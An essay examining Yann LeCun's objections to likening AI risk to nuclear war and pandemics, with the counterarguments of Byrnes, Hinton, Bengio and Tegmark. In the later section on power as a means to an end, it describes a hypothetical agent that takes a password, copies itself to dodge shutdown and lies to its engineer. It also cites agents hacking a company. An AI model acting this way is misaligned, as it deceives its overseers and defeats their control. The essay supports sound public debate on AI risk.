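# Yann LeCun's rejection of comparisons between AI risk and nuclear weapons or pandemics

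## The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and LeCun's objection

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers signed it, according to Kevin Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

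The chief executives of three leading AI companies signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun. LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta at the time, did not sign. None of Meta's leaders had signed either, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

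An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. LeCun has argued since before 2023 that fears of such a risk from AI are misplaced. In his view, AI is a tool that people design and can make safe, and it does not belong in a list with nuclear weapons and deadly diseases.

### What the comparison can mean

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that they wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the risks and how to address them, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the aim was to help people voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. Because the statement was so short, people could read the comparison in several ways.

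The most modest reading of the statement is that governments and researchers should give the risk from AI a similar priority to nuclear war and pandemics. The wording directly supports this reading, which requires no view about how an AI catastrophe would unfold or how likely one is. Someone who thought extinction quite unlikely could still sign because of what is at stake. In the press release, Hendrycks mostly emphasized effort, arguing that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that "the same level of effort is needed" for future AI systems.

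A stronger reading is that AI could cause harm in a similar way to a bomb or a virus. The press release encouraged something like this reading with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". But the headline compares only scale, and the statement does not describe how AI would cause harm. Roose observed that researchers who fear large disruptions from AI sometimes do not explain how these would happen. Nuclear war would come from weapons that states build deliberately, while a pandemic can start with a virus that nobody made, so it is hard to see what common way of causing harm the signatories could have had in mind.

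The comparison can also mean that states should control AI somewhat as they control nuclear technology. The statement does not propose this, but some of its signatories had already done so. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had called for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Altman had also backed government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. A reader who knew this could easily take the statement as the start of a campaign for regulation.

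The clearest example of the difference between these readings is Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security who signed the statement. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI was a risk of about the same order as pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously without panic. He had thought, "I would put those three in the same bucket", and spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics seemed to him a very low bar. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wanted AI risk to receive more attention, weaker evidence that they thought AI might kill everyone, and almost no evidence of which laws they favoured.

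### LeCun and the systems he works on

LeCun's standing in this dispute comes from his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. In 1989 he built a system that recognised handwritten digits (Grant Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He is best known for convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned detectors across every part of an image. While working at Meta, he was also a professor at New York University. He left Meta in 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University (2026).

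AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", a phrase LeCun was already using at Meta. He dislikes the more common "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk in which he explained this. He often uses the term "human-level AI" instead, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks.

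LeCun does not think today's most successful systems, large language models, will get there. Engineers train these models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and then predicting the next one. What it learns in training is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

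Meta, LeCun's employer, at first restricted its language model LLaMA to selected researchers, but the weights soon leaked online, and two US senators wrote to the company asking whether it had been irresponsible. Meta nevertheless continued to favor open models, whose weights anyone can download and which LeCun and others often call "open source". LeCun has defended releasing weights openly throughout, so his view of the danger also bears on Meta's strategy. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and the executives who signed the statement had commercial interests too.

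### What he said, and what he said it about

LeCun has used much the same words about AI doom for years, though what he scorned has varied a good deal. People often quote him without including the question he was answering.

LeCun's objection predates the statement. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. That argument addressed whether an intelligent machine would want power.

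In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. LeCun discussed the letter the next month with Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng describes the idea that AI could escape and overpower humanity as hype. LeCun agrees, and adds that using ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have made people think human-level intelligence is closer than it is.

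His most quoted remark comes from a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, two weeks after the statement. Chloe Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, wrote that he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Jeremy Kahn (2023), who attended the event, wrote in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* that LeCun found one scenario "just preposterous": that people accidentally build a superintelligence and it escapes their control before they realise what has happened. Kahn's account is more specific and probably the better guide. If it is right, LeCun was dismissing a sudden, unnoticed takeover, which is only one of the ways an AI catastrophe might happen, and he was not talking about pandemics or nuclear war.

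At the same event, LeCun conceded that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and likened worrying about it now to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. He also told reporters that people who imagine catastrophes have large language models in mind, and "they say it's not safe. They are right." But he said such models were not the future and predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Later that month, he argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto.

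In another interview that year, published by TIME as *Yann LeCun*, he compared the idea of someone using AI to create a deadly pathogen to the plot of a James Bond film, and repeated that nobody had a design for a superintelligent system. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that fears of AI wiping out humanity were "preposterous" and owed more to science fiction than reality. Doug Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes these remarks and partly disputes them. That same month, he asked experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up on Facebook and ended up in a public argument with Bengio, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*.

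By this point he was rejecting existential risk from AI in general, whereas in June he had rejected only one version of it. On 26 January 2024 he told TIME that the whole idea was "preposterous", a word he had used before. Later in 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he called this "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, has a fairer summary of his position in the host's introduction, which says he believes that human-level machines will come one day, will be good, and will not escape human control. The "B.S." remark on its own is easy to misread as a claim that machines will never be smart enough to threaten humanity.

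From late 2024 LeCun spent more time on the alternative he wanted to build. He lectured at Columbia University that October on machines that could reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe", and in Paris in February 2025 he described his preferred systems as "controllable and safe by design". He continued to contrast these systems with large language models. In January 2026 he warned in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", a phrase NYU Courant (2026) repeats from the headline. He made the same case in April at Brown University, where he complained that companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that large language models would reach human-level intelligence. His 2023 forecast that developers would soon drop these models had not come true.

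In May 2026 LeCun complained about the effects of the warnings. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" as well as wrong, and said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction. Jake Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports the phrase as describing chief executives who predict mass unemployment. If LeCun is right about the students, that is a good reason to word the warnings carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

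### His answer to the statement

LeCun addressed the comparison most directly in a short post, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *What You May Have Missed #30* reprinted among the reactions to the 2023 statement. He wrote that AI amplifies human intelligence, which is "an intrinsically Good Thing, unlike nuclear weapons and ...". He added that nobody had "a credible blueprint to come anywhere close to human-level AI", and concluded, "Once we do, we will come up with ways to make it safe."

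Many other critics disliked the statement, often for nearly the opposite reason to LeCun's. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who had signed were best placed to do so. LeCun complained that the signatories had misjudged a beneficial technology. In the post, he claims that AI has a different purpose from a weapon or a pathogen, that dangerous AI does not yet exist, and that developers can design AI to be safe.

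LeCun's claim about purpose depends on a small change of terms. The signatories had listed pandemics and nuclear war, which are events that governments try to prevent, but LeCun replied about pathogens and nuclear weapons, which are things. His reply works well against someone who thinks AI is a kind of weapon, since AI, unlike a warhead, is built for uses such as teaching children and reading medical scans. It is much weaker against the modest reading, that AI risk deserves a similar priority, because a technology can be good for nearly everyone who uses it and still carry some chance of disaster. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement even though they run companies that build AI for its benefits.

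A more serious objection to giving dangerous AI priority now is that it does not yet exist. The AI researcher François Chollet went further than LeCun, writing that no existing model or technique could pose an extinction risk, even if one extrapolated its abilities far into the future. Hendrycks offered a precedent in reply. He wanted conversations like those nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb. But as The Algorithmic Bridge objected, those scientists had a well-tested physical theory to reason from, and it is not obvious that AI researchers have anything comparable for human-level AI. The objection that dangerous AI does not yet exist also gets weaker as AI gets more capable, and LeCun himself expects human-level AI eventually.

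Once it does, LeCun's objection depends entirely on the claim that its makers can design it to be safe. He predicts this in the post but gives no argument for it. He believes it because of the kind of machine he wants to build in place of large language models, one that would plan its actions to meet set objectives and could not act outside built-in limits.

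## LeCun's case that AI can be designed to be safe

### Purpose, and the wish to dominate

LeCun's case begins with the purpose of AI. At a festival in Cannes in February 2024, he shared a panel with Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. Brakel said humanity had already decided to handle some technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear research, with special care. Wodecki (2024), in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*, reports that LeCun called the nuclear analogy "ridiculous". LeCun said AI is "a technology to make people smarter", while nuclear weapons are "designed to wipe out entire cities". He wanted people to judge AI by whether humanity would be better off with it.

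Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, made the point more precisely. She said a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas AI can be applied in many ways. By her reasoning, AI should be compared to nuclear physics, which also gives us power stations and cancer treatment. That supports LeCun's case, but governments watch nuclear power stations very closely even though nobody builds them to do harm.

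LeCun has said much less about pathogens, but the contrast also applies to them. Engineers choose what they train an AI system to do and can discard a version that behaves badly, whereas nobody chooses what a virus does. It evolves to spread, regardless of the effect on the people it infects.

The difference in purpose is reassuring only if a machine reliably does what its makers built it to do. LeCun thinks people who fear it won't are mistaken about intelligence. He told TIME that Hinton expects a more intelligent entity to want to take over, and that this is "just wrong". Even among humans, he said, the cleverest people are mostly not the ones who want to lead. As in 2019, he said the desire to dominate evolved, but only in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but not social, and have no desire to dominate anybody.

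LeCun discussed AI takeover on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. According to *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun said that machines would take over only if someone specifically designed them to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so".

The orangutan example refutes the claim that intelligence always brings a drive to dominate, since one intelligent species without that drive is enough. But a system could be dangerous without it, and the orangutan is a poor example for LeCun because people have brought orangutans close to extinction, largely by clearing their forests, without any wish to dominate them. Hinton and Bengio worry about something similar, a machine that gathers resources or avoids shutdown as an instrumental goal, because doing so helps it achieve its other goals.

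### Turbojets and trial and error

If a machine goes wrong in a way nobody intended, LeCun expects engineers to find the fault and fix it, as they did with the turbojet. In the TIME interview, he compared the fear of a sudden takeover to imagining that someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Anyone can think of ways for an engine to explode, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise and decades of fine-tuning.

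He also expects AI to improve in stages, reaching the level of a rat or a cat before that of a person. A rat-level system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and TechSpot quotes him as saying "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". He accepts that mistakes along the way may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but doesn't think those mistakes will wipe out humanity.

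TIME's editors added a note to this part of the interview, pointing out that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. The way those deaths made flying safer is a bigger problem for LeCun than their number, since he already accepts some deaths. After a crash, investigators examined the wreckage and manufacturers changed the other aircraft of the same type. That method works only if a failure leaves people alive to study it. Nobody could learn to prevent nuclear war by going through several of them, so in this respect nuclear war is a better comparison for the feared AI catastrophe than a turbojet is. Pandemics fit LeCun's argument somewhat better, since health authorities have learned a good deal from small outbreaks.

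Much of LeCun's case depends on whether the first AI failures are small. Gradual progress would make that more likely. But engineers can learn about a very capable system from a rat-level one only if the two fail in similar ways. A rat-level system can't work out that engineers are testing it, or talk them out of switching it off. Engineers could see it pass every test and still not know whether a cleverer system would do those things. And "you just don't build it" requires every developer to stop, including those whose competitors haven't.

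In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next airliner was to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world and AI is not. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems already need testing and government approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk from them is tiny. That is a fair answer for a product with a narrow use, where regulators know what counts as failure, but it doesn't cover a general system more capable than people, which is what the signatories had in mind.

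The airliner estimate is also hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. He told TIME that safety was an engineering problem "we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. If so, nobody can yet show that such a system will be dangerous or that it will be as safe as an airliner. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but the lack of a design is a reason to be unsure rather than that confident.

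In *Munk AI debate* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a related confusion in the Munk Debate. LeCun suggested there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes draws an analogy to fire, where an outside observer can say that fires seldom spread through cities, but the fire chief has to think about that danger constantly.

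### A machine that checks its plans before it acts

LeCun does have the outline of a design, which he calls objective-driven AI. He described much of it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. At its centre is a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action. He explains it to James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Given the state of the world at time t and a possible action, the model predicts the state at time t + 1:

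next state = f(current state, action)

By applying f repeatedly, the system can predict where a sequence of actions would lead. A cost function gives each predicted outcome a number, with lower numbers for better outcomes, and guardrails mark some outcomes as forbidden. Before acting, the system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost among those that break no guardrail.

Engineers would train the world model on video and other sensory data as well as text. The model would predict a simplified description of a scene instead of every pixel, leaving out the many details that are impossible to predict, such as the texture of a carpet. LeCun calls this a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

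Suppose a household robot has to clear a dinner table with a sharp knife among the plates, while a toddler plays between the table and the dishwasher. The cost it minimises is the time the job takes, and one guardrail says it must never bring a blade within a metre of a person. Carrying everything straight across would take 20 seconds, but the guardrail rules this out because the world model predicts that the knife would pass right beside the child. The robot instead goes round the other side of the table, which takes 35 seconds, because waiting for the child to leave might take several minutes.

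A language model controlling the same robot would instead write out instructions one word at a time. These would probably be careful, because its developers had trained it to give careful answers, but nothing in the basic design predicts where the knife will go and blocks the instruction if a child is in the way. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun called language models "intrinsically unsafe" for much this reason, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He said developers can control them only by training, and a prompt unlike anything in that training can undo it. In his design, engineers would hardwire the guardrails so that no prompt could switch them off.

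This is a real advantage, because engineers could inspect a guardrail on its own and nobody could talk the robot out of it. But LeCun's phrase "safe by construction" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because the guardrail checks only what the world model predicts will happen in the kitchen. If the model wrongly predicts that the toddler will stay put, the robot may follow an approved plan and run into her. The guardrail also has to recognise blades, and it might miss a pizza cutter. Engineers would probably have to train both prediction and recognition on examples, and LeCun objects to language models because their training fails in unfamiliar situations.

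LeCun has become a little more cautious about how easily guardrails can be designed. In 2023 he told TIME that designing them was less difficult than people made out, because it was somewhat like designing laws for people. That comparison is not very reassuring, since people often find loopholes in laws. By July 2025 he was saying that choosing objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one.

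### Byrnes's objection to the design

Byrnes had already argued in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that this unsolved part was the important one. He concentrates on the cost function because it determines what the machine tries to achieve. In LeCun's 2022 paper, part of the cost function is fixed in advance and the machine can't change it. This part might assign a high cost to damage and to a low battery, the robot's versions of pain and hunger, and a low cost to new experiences, to make the robot curious. It might also include social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise, and disliking their pain.

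Byrnes thinks hunger, pain and curiosity would all make the machine harder to control. A robot with a strong drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. Engineers could leave out hunger, but he doubts they could leave out curiosity, which the machine may need to learn. LeCun's more recent account supports Byrnes on curiosity. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should try actions whose results they can't confidently predict, then correct their models, and he called this a form of curiosity.

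The social drives are supposed to make the machine kind, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write them. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so he had to guess how they would work. He imagined raters scoring video clips for how much joy or pain the people in them felt. Engineers would train a neural network on these ratings and freeze it inside the robot as its measure of kindness. Such a robot might get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, as long as they kept thanking it.

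The mechanism behind this is quite general. Any score that a network learns from examples will be wrong about some unfamiliar situations. A system that plans by search goes through many possible actions looking for the best score, so it tends to land on plans that the score wrongly rates as excellent. In the kitchen, the robot would tend to pick whichever fast route its guardrail wrongly rated as safe. Better searching would make this worse, because the system would find more of the mistakes.

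Some of the criticism depends on Byrnes's guess about the details. A commenter on his post pointed out that the cost function would probably receive the world model's simplified description instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease one of the problems but wouldn't remove it. Another response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections. LeCun's later descriptions focus less on innate drives and more on tasks and guardrails, which avoids the trouble with hunger. Byrnes answers that an ordinary task, such as designing a better solar cell, can also give a machine reasons to seek control.

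LeCun doesn't seem to have answered Byrnes directly. The nearest thing to a reply is his 2025 admission that the problem is unsolved, which means they disagree less than it appears. Byrnes agrees that a safe machine of this kind is probably possible, since the design resembles the human brain and humans are sometimes kind. They disagree mainly about the order of work. LeCun expects to work out safety as the machines gradually improve, while Byrnes would halt the rest of the research until somebody has solved this part. He fears that people could otherwise learn how to build a powerful machine without knowing how to make it friendly.

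Nobody can yet settle by experiment whether LeCun's design would be safe. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed current world models to be brittle. LeCun has so far explained where safety measures would fit in his design, but hasn't specified what they would be.

### How his forecasts about language models have fared

Most developers are building language models in the meantime. At Davos, LeCun called these models intrinsically unsafe but added that this was "not particularly dangerous because they're not particularly smart either".

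In March 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". He said a model retrieves its answer from accumulated knowledge rather than thinking about it. He also argued that text contains too little information. By his estimate, a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from all the public text on the internet. By January 2025 he had cut his estimate of the visual data by a factor of ten and developers were training models on more text, so the two quantities came out roughly equal, but he still held that text contains too little information.

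The claim about reasoning had failed by the end of 2026. In May a language model from OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem, and in September the company solved the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Claude can't have retrieved the proof from its training text, because nobody had published one.

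Marcus (2026), another sceptic about language models, stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the work for months. He is right that this was a collaboration, and we can't infer much from it about whether Claude could have planned the whole project alone. But a system that couldn't really reason would not have been much help with the Riemann hypothesis.

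LeCun has a partial defence, which he made before these results. In July 2025 he treated mathematics, and perhaps coding, as special cases in which people think by writing things down. He also told Manyika that some systems are "no longer pure LLMs", because they generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. This works particularly well for programs and proofs, which a computer can check. These points are reasonable, but in the 2025 interview he also said that once a system reached human-level intelligence, people could no longer call it a large language model. If every important improvement turns a language model into something else, his forecast that language models will fall short can never be wrong.

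His forecasts about the industry are easier to check. At Davos, a year and a half after he first predicted that developers would drop language models, he said that within three to five years nobody "in their right mind" would use them as the central component of an AI system. That forecast has until January 2030 to come true, but nearly two years after Davos, the leading companies are still building on these models.

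His claims about the physical world have held up much better. In 2024 he pointed out that language models could pass the bar exam but couldn't learn to fill a dishwasher, or to drive in 20 hours as any 17-year-old can. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that nobody had yet built a fully self-driving car, or a robot that does a task without training for it. He explained that coding and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Williams similarly suggests that the ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

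LeCun's broader answer in 2026 is that people overrate these systems because the systems are good with words. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "they fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language", although they are "completely helpless" in the physical world. Fluent language surely does mislead people, but it can't explain the systems' success in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean tests only whether each step follows. LeCun gave the lecture in April, before the year's run of famous proofs began.

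A system that is helpless in a kitchen can still do a lot of damage through a computer alone, as happened when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun said at Brown that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". His own statements give him more reason to worry than he admits. He considers language models an unsafe design but doesn't mind because they are not very smart, and that reason gets weaker as they improve. He also doesn't expect them to be replaced quickly. He told the audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI.

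## The answers of Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark, and the evidence on control

### Power as a means to an end

Hinton thinks a machine could be dangerous without any inborn wish to dominate. In September 2026 he said that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even when nobody is using it to do harm. He said the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", not our well-being, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

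Bengio set out this argument in a June 2023 interview with the Canadian news site The Hub. A system has to keep running to achieve its goal, so self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. Controlling its surroundings, including the people who could switch it off, helps it keep running. The system may therefore need "to please us, to fool us".

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website online over a weekend. The agent works out that spare servers and the administrator's password would help. It also sees in the calendar that an engineer will shut it down on Saturday night for an update, leaving the website unattended for an hour. If the agent is capable enough, its best plan may be to take the password, start a second copy of itself on a spare server and tell the engineer that the shutdown went as scheduled. It needs no ambition or resentment to do this. Servers, passwords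 and staying switched on would be just as useful to an agent looking for a new drug, so the owners can't avoid the problem by choosing a harmless task.

This is a good answer to LeCun's claim that machines would take over only if someone specifically designed them to. It is weaker as a forecast, because an agent can often get more servers by asking for them, which is easier than stealing a password. A commenter on Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) objected that such arguments show what is possible but not what is likely, and that engineers may find the problem fairly easy to avoid in practice.

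LeCun would use guardrails to prevent this. Bengio doubts they would work because it is very hard to make a machine do what people intend. People's written instructions will not fully match what they mean, and a capable system can amplify the mismatch. The website's owners wanted the agent to keep the site online without lying to their staff, but their instructions left out the condition about lying.

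### Hinton's estimates

Hinton said in 2023 that there was about a 10% chance that AI would be catastrophic for humanity, and he raised the figure a year later. In a Guardian interview in October 2026, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades at 10% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had complained the month before that the number was not based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could happen, and that he was not making a prediction. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

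Huang is right that the figure is not a measurement, and Hinton more or less agrees. On the BBC's Newsnight in September, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but said that nobody really knows how to make one. He also said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports. It is hard to see how Hinton can rule out 1% if nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but LeCun's "zero concerns" seems even harder to justify.

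Hinton has also shortened his estimate of how far away such a disaster might be, from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or less. In November 2026 he warned that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming, according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). Engineers learned a lot from Chernobyl, so a disaster on that scale would still leave room for the trial and error that LeCun relies on. Hinton fears a takeover more, because he thinks people would get no second chance.

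### Bengio's case for precaution

Bengio relies less on numbers. He told The Hub that he didn't know whether machines smarter than people were three years away or thirty. Researchers might need decades to find the missing ingredients, he said, "but can we take a chance?" He wanted to start preparing either way, because governments had spent decades doing little about climate change. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

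The danger he stressed most was misuse. He said that once very powerful AI is easily available, someone with bad intentions or a poor understanding of it will almost certainly give it instructions that could lead to a catastrophe. One of his fears is that somebody will design a pathogen with AI's help.

One objection to precaution is that people can imagine any number of catastrophes that nobody can rule out. LeCun made a similar argument at the Munk Debate, saying that the extinction scenarios were impossible to disprove but the risk was negligible. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, the other side answered that nobody has evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, whereas there is clear evidence that AI is improving. That reply is fair, and it justifies research into the danger and some preparation, but it doesn't establish how much governments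 should give up to be safe.

In a September 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, Bengio called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons" and asked for institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. He said one extreme outcome could be the destruction of humanity, but that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

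LeCun's usual reply, that people design nuclear weapons to destroy cities and AI to make us smarter, doesn't answer this. Nobody designed the chemicals in old refrigerators to damage the ozone layer, but governments still restricted them by treaty. LeCun could fairly respond that scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer before the treaty.

Bengio and LeCun agree that safe AI is possible. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that is "designed to be trustworthy and safe", and the governments of Canada and Germany have since given it 300 million Canadian dollars.

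### The Munk Debate

In April 2023 LeCun told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Facebook that he thought neither Hinton nor Bengio believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the letter asking for a pause and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun answered that Bengio was worried about disruption to politics, the economy and the environment, and probably not about an AI that suddenly escaped control. LeCun may have been partly right at the time, since Bengio told The Hub in June that he had only been thinking about these questions for a few months. But by the end of May Hinton and Bengio had both signed the statement on extinction.

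At the Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark spoke in favour of the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

Tegmark first answered LeCun's argument from trial and error. He said that the damage a technology can do at once grows with its power, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. People can make weaker technology safe by refining it step by step, but he did not think this would work for superhuman intelligence. This is probably the best version of the comparison with nuclear war, because it depends on how much harm a single failure can do rather than on the technology's purpose.

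In his own interview with The Hub, Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours and destroy us as a by-product, much as people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might tell an obedient AI to do it. Or people might gradually hand over control, because companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete the ones that didn't.

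LeCun's design for safe AI is meant to prevent a runaway system. On misuse, he told The Hub that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, and so will have more powerful AI. His example was social networks, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda. That works because a network can remove the posts it misses the next day, but with a new pathogen it might be too late to correct a failed defence.

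LeCun has a weaker answer to the gradual loss of control. He expects AI to remain subservient, but obedient machines wouldn't prevent this, since everyone in Tegmark's example hands over control willingly. Mitchell gave a better answer when she doubted that AI would become capable enough to replace people in every part of life, at least in the near future.

LeCun cited nuclear technology as a precedent for giving up AI if it proves unsafe. He told The Hub that people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s, then gave them up because they were too dangerous. This example supports his opponents at least as much as it supports him. A treaty banning nuclear explosions in space was one reason the rocket project ended, and the countries that gave up nuclear cars kept building nuclear weapons because their rivals had them.

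Tegmark preferred a precedent from biology. Drug companies have to persuade a regulator that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, and he wanted the same requirement for AI companies.

The speakers also disagreed widely about probability. Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, recorded Tegmark's estimate as more than 10%. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt first gave Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%, but Bengio corrected him. That range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

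Bengio's case for precaution depends on this disagreement more than he suggests. With about eight billion people in the world, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, while a chance of one in 100 million means an expected loss of 80. Governments should make a huge effort to reduce the first risk, but they have more urgent problems than the second.

The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) counts this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system broke down at the end and people had to vote later by email, so the change may only reflect who replied. Most of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat, although 92% had said beforehand that they were willing to change their minds.

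### Lobbying and expert opinion

By October 2023 the dispute was partly about motives. LeCun posted on Facebook asking sceptical experts to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in the comments. According to The Peak, LeCun called the doomsday threats imagined and wanted more attention to facts and less to hypotheticals. Bengio was worried, much as he had been in June, about bad actors and about systems whose drive to preserve themselves might come to threaten people.

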